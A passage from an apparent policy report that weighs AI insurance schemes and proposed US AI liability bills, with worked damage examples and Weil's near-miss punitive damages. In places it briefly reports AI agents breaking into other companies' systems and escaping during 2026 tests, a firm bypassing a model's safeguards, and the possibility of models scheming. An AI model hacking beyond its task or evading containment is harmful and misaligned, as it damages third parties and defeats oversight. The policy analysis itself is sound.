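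Schwarcz and Wolff explain convincingly why cyber insurers rewarded caution so poorly. It is harder to know how many attacks insurance prevented, because companies hid so many of the attacks they suffered. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report incidents instead of relying on insurers to collect the data.

### Could AI insurers do better?

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously instead of sending an annual questionnaire, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. They could learn about AI even faster, because testers can attack a live model cheaply, which nobody can do to a nuclear reactor. Trout also expects AI insurers to face fewer adversaries who keep changing their methods, unless the models scheme against their creators. But the 2026 break-ins happened during tests,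 so testing can also cause harm.

Trout argues that insurers don't need a long record of accidents to estimate a risk. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while a government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price the average risk of a new technology, but it doesn't show that they could tell which plants were safest. AI models also change far faster than reactor designs.

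Even a crude premium, based only on the size of a developer's operations, would give the developer a reason to do less. But like the flat charges proposed for pathogen experiments, it wouldn't reward the developer for taking more care.

Trout's strongest argument is that an insurer covering all the competing developers would have more reason than any one of them to fund safety research. A developer that discovers a better safeguard pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the result. The insurer would save money on every client that used the safeguard. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became, in practice, a requirement for getting insurance. Car insurers later lobbied for airbags.

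These insurers covered many similar products and paid frequent claims, so they soon saw the savings from each improvement. Catastrophic AI accidents would be rare, so an insurer might wait decades to learn whether a safeguard had worked. It could still set minimum standards and pay for audits, but it would have to judge those measures by test results rather than claims.

An insurer's incentive to improve safety also depends on the liability rule. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout points out that a single insurer covering every developer might therefore prefer not to raise the industry's standard, since that would make its other clients easier to sue. Under strict liability, the insurer could reduce claims only by reducing harm or disputing who caused it. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends combining strict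 liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear power

Trout wants the law to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for catastrophes. Each would need roughly $2 billion of cover or more. The insurer couldn't exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and a developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Trout considers a broad requirement of about $100 million much worse, because insurers would spread their attention over many small clients and exclude catastrophes.

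Nobody sells the cover that Trout's plan requires. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5%. To avoid a shortage like the one in pollution insurance, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to supply the cover jointly.

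A mutual could also run a shared industry layer like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. That Act spreads the shared charge over 95 reactors, so an owner who makes somebody else's reactor safer gets only about 1% of the savings. If six AI developers split the charge, each would get about 17% and have a much stronger reason to inspect the others. But AI developers compete fiercely and might not want a rival's engineers examining an unreleased model.

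The government would cover losses too large for the industry. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government charge developers for this cover. In Trout's later summary, each developer would pay a premium based on its risk, which would work like a tax on that risk, and the government could spend the money on safety. Price-Anderson, by contrast, does not charge reactor owners for losses above its cap. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities.

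Trout (2024) doesn't expect insurance to replace regulation, and says so explicitly in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Trout argues only that insurers' work on risks and safer designs would make regulation easier.

### Who would pay for a $50 billion loss

Suppose a developer's model causes $50 billion of damage. The limits below are invented for illustration, except that the first follows Trout's proposed minimum.

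| Layer | Who pays | Illustrative limit | Share of the $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The responsible developer's insurer | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Industry charge | Six developers, up to $3 billion each | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Government backstop | The government, using premiums first and then taxes | $80 billion | $30 billion |
| Above $100 billion | Nobody has promised to pay | – | – |

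The responsible developer pays $3 billion, the same as each of its competitors. Without the scheme, if the developer had $40 billion in assets and no insurance, victims could have taken all $40 billion and still been $10 billion short. The scheme therefore gives victims another $10 billion, but it also saves the developer's owners $37 billion.

Now suppose a precaution would reduce the yearly chance of this disaster by 1 in 1,000. It is worth $50 million a year to society. Its yearly value to the developer, ignoring harm to the developer's own business, depends on whether premiums reflect the care it takes:

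| Arrangement | Developer with $40 billion | Start-up with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $40 million | $1 million |
| All three layers, premiums ignore care | $3 million | $1 million |
| All three layers, premiums reflect care | $50 million | $50 million |

The last row would hold only if the industry layer charged each developer in advance for its own risk, instead of splitting the bill equally afterwards. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right that insurers can't measure care, the middle row is more realistic, and the scheme would make a rich developer much less careful. One safeguard would be to let the insurers and the government recover their money from a developer that is responsible for the harm and can afford to repay them, as the 1976 swine flu law let the government do with negligent vaccine makers. The precaution would then be worth $40 million again to the richer developer.

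The industry layer could also fail when victims need it. A catastrophe might frighten investors away from every AI company at once, and a developer that depended on new investment could then struggle to find $3 billion. It may also be unclear when the layers should pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an insured "AI incident". A reactor accident happens at a known site, but a cyberattack might involve models from several developers, or a model that nobody can identify.

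### Would risky work move to uninsured developers?

The Texas rule reduced harm because it covered every producer, including those with the least to lose. Trout's requirement would cover only frontier developers, most of which could already pay $2 billion. Trout accepts that insurance would do little to help the largest developers pay for a catastrophe, and defends the requirement mainly as a way to counter competitive pressure, overconfidence and too little safety research. The evidence from oil wells and fuel tanks doesn't test those benefits.

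Extending the requirement to smaller developers would keep out more of the judgment-proof ones, but it would also protect the largest from competition. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2026, but twice the annual revenue of Cohere, a smaller developer, a year earlier. Trout suggests that smaller developers could buy less cover, in proportion to their activity. This would be fairer if danger grew with size, but a small team working on biological weapons could do more harm than a large company selling office software.

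A mutual insurer owned by the leading developers could make entry even harder, because those developers would help set new competitors' premiums. US antitrust law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily refusing members, according to Trout, but an excessive premium would be harder to challenge when nobody knows the true risk.

The requirement probably wouldn't drive the largest developers abroad, because $200 million a year is small compared with the American market. It would do more to discourage them from releasing open weights. An insurer can't monitor a model that anyone can download and alter, so it would probably charge more to cover one or refuse to cover it. But models already released would stay available, and a small team that modified one would fall outside a rule written for frontier developers.

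A foreign developer would have to buy insurance only if the law made it a condition of selling in the United States. Even then, a company that gave its model away might have no American business to regulate. American companies that used the model could still be sued, so their own insurers might ask which model they ran and charge more if its developer was uninsured. That would reduce commercial use of such models, but it wouldn't affect a military laboratory or a foreign state project, which needs neither customers nor an insurer.

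## Proposed AI liability laws tested against the evidence

Insurance requirements and liability rules do nothing about developers that the law leaves out, so the definitions in proposed AI liability laws will largely determine whether dangerous work becomes safer or moves elsewhere. Legislators and advocates in the United States have proposed several such laws, but none had been enacted by early December 2026. The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

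### What the proposals would do

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could adopt, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable for a catastrophe its AI model causes. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only developers that have carried out a training run of more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and control a model capable of such harm. Victims can sue if the harm reached the state or its residents, or if people there could use the model, so a developer can't escape liability by moving its offices.

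The ARCH Act declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. In the EcoHealth cases, relatives of COVID-19 victims failed to persuade the courts that virus research was abnormally dangerous. A statute would spare people harmed by AI from having to make the same argument. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before releasing them.

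The bill's indemnity clause needs redrafting because, read literally, it voids developers' liability insurance. To stop developers from passing their damages on to customers, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify one. The drafters presumably didn't intend this to cover insurance, and the institute's other model bill avoids the problem by voiding only indemnities from businesses that distribute or use the AI model.

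Other strict liability proposals are narrower or less settled. New York's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (BillTrack50, 2025) would apply when a model that cost over $100 million injures somebody who wasn't using it. It went to a committee in January 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would excuse a developer whose model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. If an AI system misread a scan that a careful radiologist would also have misread, its developer would owe nothing.

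In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, as Targeted News Service reported. The Act would make developers strictly liable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. That would help the companies whose systems AI agents broke into during tests in 2026, because those companies had no contract with the developers.

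The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead extend product liability to all AI systems, regardless of the size of the model or the harm. Claimants could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also win without proving carelessness if the system was dangerously defective when the developer sold or distributed it. The bill counts financial loss as harm, which would remove an obstacle that hacked companies might face under negligence law. It has been with the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025.

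Hawley is also behind a bill on AI hacking, with Senator Chris Murphy. It would amend the main US hacking statute, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. A developer that failed to install reasonable safeguards would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The agent's operator would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage. Roll Call described a plan to introduce the bill, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had already introduced it.

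The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would reduce liability instead. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. A frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The harm must involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for this protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and then publish a summary of its tests.

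A bipartisan draft in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the override included liability statutes, it could temporarily block all the state proposals. A state that passed the ARCH Act, for example, might have to wait until the override expired to apply it.

### Where the work could still go

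The table shows whether developers could avoid liability under each of the five main proposals by moving risky work to each of four destinations. "Closed" means moving there wouldn't help much, and "open" means it would. SB 3444 reduces liability for the largest developers, so its row instead shows who would gain or lack protection.

| Proposal | Small or thinly funded developers | Exempt institutions | Foreign developers | Internal or unreleased use |
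|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Open below $10^{26}$ operations | Open for federal laboratories, mostly closed for universities training frontier models | Partly open: liable, but may have no assets in the US | Closed for catastrophes, open for smaller harms |
| AI LEAD Act | Mostly closed if a solvent customer uses the system | Partly open: names government bodies but may not end their immunity | Mostly closed if a solvent US customer uses the system | Mostly open: key tests refer to sale or distribution |
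| Hawley–Murphy bill | Mostly closed, for hacking only | Open for intelligence agencies | Partly open: hard to prosecute a developer abroad | Mostly closed, for hacking only |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Depends on who counts as a developer | Depends on whether it ends immunity | Depends on assets in the US | Probably closed for harm to outsiders |
| SB 3444 | No shield, but little money to pay victims | Shield for any that train a frontier model | Shield on the same terms | Shield uncertain before release |

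The ARCH Act does least about small developers. A team that adapts an existing model uses a tiny fraction of the Act's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, and as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will need less computing power too. Texas cut orphan wells by extending its bond requirement to all oil producers, including the small ones that had left the most wells behind, whereas the ARCH Act would leave out the AI developers most like them. The threshold spares thousands of harmless start-ups the cost of strict liability, but computing use is a poor guide to whether a company could pay damages.

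Another gap is that the ARCH Act makes a company that controls a frontier developer liable only if it has "day-to-day managerial authority" over the AI work. A parent company could therefore fund a subsidiary with few assets, stay out of its daily management and avoid liability when the subsidiary can't pay. The evidence against this clause is more direct than the evidence against any other in these bills. After the *Bestfoods* ruling gave American parent companies similar protection, their subsidiaries released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground.

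If an AI developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the AI LEAD Act could make the "deployer", the business or person using the system, owe whatever the developer would have owed. Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) bill, HB 712, would also let victims sue the deployer instead in some circumstances. A customer with money to lose would then have a reason to ask whether a start-up is insured. Superfund gave wealthy waste producers a similar reason to choose their contractors carefully or do the work themselves. But customers might refuse to deal with any small developer, as polymer suppliers refused to sell to implant makers they couldn't assess. The rule also fails when a start-up runs its own system and has no customer to hold liable.

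Murphy has suggested that executives could go to jail under the Hawley–Murphy bill, a threat that could deter even a team with no assets. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general has proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitor for technology companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes. A monitor can also restrain a company that couldn't pay a fine.

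Exempt institutions are a harder problem. The ARCH Act exempts accredited universities, among other bodies, unless they are also a frontier developer in the case, so a university that trained its own frontier model would probably be liable, while one that adapted somebody else's would not. Government is a larger gap, because the main law that lets injured people sue federal agencies doesn't allow strict liability claims, and a state can't change that. The AI LEAD Act includes government bodies in its definition of a "person", but courts usually require clearer wording before they set immunity aside. The hacking statute that Hawley and Murphy would amend already exempts the authorised work of US intelligence agencies.

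The AI LEAD Act bars foreign developers from deploying their systems in the United States unless they have an agent there who can receive court papers. This makes them easier to sue, but the agent doesn't have to own anything that could pay a judgment. A bond or an American insurance policy would help victims more. The customer rule matters more than the agent requirement because it makes an uninsured foreign model riskier for an American business to use.

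The bills differ most on internal use. The ARCH Act covers training as well as release, so a developer would owe damages if an unreleased model caused a catastrophe. But none of the known break-ins of 2026 came close to $1 billion of damage, so the Act would not have helped their victims. The AI LEAD Act covers systems that developers build for their own use, but its main tests are whether the product was defective, or had a safer alternative, at the time of sale or distribution, and a model that never left the company was never sold or distributed. The Hawley–Murphy bill fits the break-ins best, since a developer that had seen its agents escape once could hardly deny knowing that they could hack.

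SB 3444 protects only developers that have trained a frontier model, so it would encourage large companies to keep risky work instead of moving it to small ones. That would reduce leakage but weaken the large companies' reason to take care. A developer could publish an undemanding protocol, follow it and keep the shield after a careless release. The conditions also include a release report, which a developer would not have if an unreleased model caused a disaster, though an agreement that let a federal agency test its models might satisfy the conditions instead. If it didn't, the shield would give developers a reason to release a model rather than keep it inside for longer tests. The shield would apply only to claims under Illinois law, so victims elsewhere could still try to sue under their own laws.

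### An adapted Chinese model causes $2 billion of damage

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and releases its weights. Two years later, an American start-up with $20 million in assets downloads the model, removes some of its safeguards and turns it into an agent that runs warehouses. A logistics group with $3 billion in assets buys the agent. The agent sends dangerous commands to other companies' equipment and destroys $2 billion of their property.

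Under the ARCH Act, the damage is large enough to count as a catastrophe, but the start-up isn't a frontier developer because it never did a large enough training run. The Act doesn't apply to the logistics group either, since it only used the agent. The Chinese company is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of releasing the weights. It would probably owe the whole $2 billion, because removing safeguards from an open-weight model is foreseeable. If it has no assets in the United States that a court could seize, victims would collect nothing from it.

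The AI LEAD Act has no computing threshold, so the start-up counts as the developer of its own agent. The victims would have to prove that the agent was defective or the start-up careless, which looks possible because the start-up removed safeguards. They could collect the start-up's $20 million. Because the start-up couldn't pay the remaining $1.98 billion, the logistics group could owe it, even if the group had used the agent as intended.

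| Who pays | Assets within reach | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act, if victims prove a defect or carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Logistics group | $3 billion | $0 | $1.98 billion |
| Chinese company | None | $0, though it owes $2 billion | $0 |
| Left unpaid | – | $2 billion | $0 |

The ARCH Act leaves other law in place, so victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims, but they might again recover only the start-up's $20 million. If the start-up had run the agent itself, victims would also recover only $20 million under the AI LEAD Act. If the start-up had been careful and the agent hadn't been defective, nobody would owe anything under that Act.

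The result changes if the original model came from a wealthy American developer. Under the ARCH Act, that developer would pay the full $2 billion, although it had no part in the adaptation. This would give American companies a reason not to release open weights, but would not affect a Chinese company with no American assets, and start-ups could switch to the Chinese model. This is the clearest way the ARCH Act could increase leakage. Whether it increased total risk would depend on how the Chinese model's safeguards compared with the American model's. 葉 reports that the security firm Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about attacks and biological weapons, but such safeguards matter less once anyone can remove them.

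For a model that the developer runs itself, the ARCH Act sets no five-year limit and doesn't require the harm to be foreseeable. If courts applied only the open-weight clause to released weights, a developer could reduce its liability by releasing them. Most damage may come within five years, before newer models replace the old one, but nobody has evidence on how long a released model stays dangerous.

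The Future of Life Institute has also written a rival bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which handles this case better. Under it, a company can count as a frontier developer if it controls a sufficiently dangerous model, however little computing power it used. The start-up would be liable if the agent was defective. So would the logistics group, but only if its own conduct helped cause the damage, which means a careful customer would not have to pay on behalf of an insolvent supplier. The original developer could avoid liability by proving that somebody else substantially altered the model, unless it should have known that releasing the weights would make the alteration possible.

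### Strict liability and damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most developed case for strict AI liability, in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Under negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. But if nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk, and a court is unlikely to decide that training the model was itself careless. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, which gives it a reason to do less of the risky work or look for better safeguards.

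Even under strict liability, a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe might have happened. These damages would reflect the larger harm that the developer risked and could not have paid for.

Suppose a developer has assets $A$ and a yearly chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe that would cost $H$. It also has a yearly chance $q$ of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause. The extra damages for each smaller accident would be

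$$D = \frac{p\,(H-A)}{q}.$$

If a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident, the expected harm it could not pay for is $95 million a year. It should therefore pay an extra $950 million in damages for each smaller accident. A safeguard that halved both risks would be worth $50 million a year to society. Without the extra damages, it would save the developer only $2.5 million a year in expected payments for the disaster. With them, it would save the developer another $47.5 million, for a total of $50 million.

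This is an elegant solution to a problem that the other proposals don't address, but it works only if reducing the risk of near misses also reduces the risk of disaster. A developer might prevent near misses by stopping its agents from breaking into other companies' computers, yet leave the chance of a disaster unchanged. It would save up to $95 million a year, with little benefit to society. Courts would also need an estimate of $p$. If the chance of disaster were 1 in a million instead, the right amount would be $9.5 million, not $950 million, and courts have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that chance.

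American constitutional law would be another obstacle. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's compensation will seldom be lawful. If a hacked company lost $5 million, punitive damages of $950 million would be 190 times its loss. A start-up couldn't pay such an award, which is one reason Weil would also require insurance, but several states forbid insurers to cover punitive damages.

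Large penalties for small accidents also encourage companies to hide them. If disclosing one break-in could cost AI developers $950 million, they would have a much stronger reason to underreport than medical-device companies do. Near-miss damages would therefore need a reporting duty with its own penalties. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would help by making developers keep test results and logs for six years, and by letting a court assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

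None of the industries in the historical record had near-miss damages on this scale. The closest example is the fines the US Department of Energy imposed on nuclear contractors before an accident harmed anyone, but those were small and the department often couldn't collect them from universities. So although the theory behind Weil's proposal is sound, there is almost no direct evidence for or against it. The ARCH Act would not test the proposal, because the Act applies only after a catastrophe.

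### The case for negligence and safe harbours

Critics of strict liability worry that it would punish careful developers for accidents they couldn't have prevented and stop valuable work. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that even the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At the hearing on Hawley's proposals, Senator Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the public may face the same dangers from companies it can't sue.

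Negligence limits this problem because a careful developer owes nothing. It can also make firms of modest means, such as the one with $40 million in the running example, more careful than strict liability would. Strict liability therefore may not always make small AI companies safer. However, a team with almost no assets would be careless under either rule, and negligence gives even a rich and careful developer no reason to do less of the dangerous work.

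A safe harbour goes further by telling companies in advance what they must do to avoid liability. The federal RISE Act (text reproduced on congress.wiki) would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their systems for clients. Developers would have to publish the system's known limitations and keep them up to date, and they would stay liable for recklessness. A doctor who remained liable would have a reason to choose a reliable system, much as malpractice suits seem to encourage demand for safer medical devices. This can protect clients, but not strangers whose computers the system attacks.

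The historical evidence is stronger for safe harbours that protect suppliers who can't judge the risk. American implant research recovered after Congress protected suppliers such as DuPont, although the law may not have been the only cause. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers is in a similar position. The ARCH Act exempts such companies unless they help shape the model. This exemption seems right for companies that can't see what their customers are building.

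The case for SB 3444 is much weaker because it protects the company that decides how to train and test the model. Even the laws that protected vaccine makers and nuclear operators set up other ways to compensate victims, but SB 3444 creates no fund. There is fair evidence that protection led companies to test more vaccines, but none that it made their laboratories safer. If AI models could soon prevent many deaths, a legislature might still accept more danger for faster progress. If so, the legislature should promise to compensate victims and set safety standards itself, rather than let each developer write its own.

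The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls for more research on combining liability approaches for AI agents. One possible combination is strict liability for harm to strangers and negligence for harm to customers, who can compare products and negotiate terms. Shavell's models support that division but don't show which rule should apply when a customer's agent harms somebody else.

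### The case for licensing first

A company with $50 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and damages won't bring back the dead. Weil's proposal tries to overcome this limit on liability. Because of the same limit, supporters of licensing argue that a regulator should have to approve any model that could cause such harm before anyone trains or releases it, and that liability should deal with whatever risk remains.

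The history of nuclear power supports much of this argument. In the earlier reactor example, the owner had far too little to lose even without a cap on damages, so most of the pressure for safety had to come from regulators. Liability alone would probably work no better for AI disasters of that size.

Several proposals in Congress move in this direction. Roll Call reports that a bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day Trahan released the CLAIM Act draft.

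But licensing can move work elsewhere, as the American limit on airborne lead moved battery recycling to Mexico. A licence based on computing power would not cover the start-up in the warehouse example, and neither does the ARCH Act. Regulators must also know which safeguards to require, and experts disagree about which ones frontier models need. Once a company has its licence, it has no financial reason to reduce the remaining risk unless it can also be sued.

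The case for licensing before liability is strong for disasters that nobody could pay for, but weak for the much more common accidents whose damages somebody could pay. Courts could award damages for break-ins now, because those losses are small enough for developers to pay. The claims would also force developers to disclose how their tests went wrong, which would help a future regulator write its rules.

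### Which features have evidence behind them

The ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act and SB 3444 all omit the best-supported feature, a requirement that developers hold insurance or post a bond. The evidence for this requirement is strongest for companies that couldn't otherwise pay damages, which in AI means small developers more than Anthropic or Google. A legislature could require, say, $50 million of cover from any business that sells or runs an agent capable of breaking into computers. Insurers already sell policies of that size, though often with exclusions that the law would have to forbid. Even if insurers charged careful and careless firms the same, moving a project to a company with no assets would no longer make it cheaper. The rule still wouldn't reach a team that secretly used a downloaded model.

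The evidence moderately supports making liability depend on where the harm occurs or where the developer sells its product. Drug companies could avoid India's trial rule by moving their trials, but a rule tied to sales would have applied wherever they ran them. The ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act both take this approach. Such a rule works only on developers with customers or assets to lose, so it should affect a large foreign company more than a government laboratory or somebody who gives a model away.

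The evidence is weaker for making customers liable when a developer can't pay, because the Superfund and implant-supplier cases conflict. Capping each customer's share at an amount it could insure would make customers less likely to refuse to deal with small developers altogether. As written, the AI LEAD Act would cover harm that happened before its passage, which would help past victims but couldn't deter conduct that was already over.

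The evidence weighs against exempting parent companies from liability when they stay out of daily management, exempting the smallest developers, and granting a liability shield that requires only disclosure. It does not show whether $10^{26}$ operations is the right threshold, whether five years is long enough for open weights, or whether the threat of prison would change how executives test their models. None of the laws in the record created new liability for catastrophes alone. The best studies concern oil wells, fuel tanks and toxic waste, where losses were frequent enough for firms and insurers to learn from them.

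New laws could provide some of the missing evidence if their drafters planned for it. Comparing states, as economists did with toxic waste, wouldn't work well for the ARCH Act, because once one large state adopted it, nearly every frontier developer would face liability there, wherever it was based. Economists could instead compare developers just above the computing threshold with those just below it. That comparison would overstate the benefit if projects moved across the threshold, so economists would also need to know which teams and models had moved. Requiring developers to report large training runs, serious incidents and the sale of dangerous models would make that possible, but the ARCH Act, the AI LEAD Act and SB 3444 each omit at least one of these requirements.
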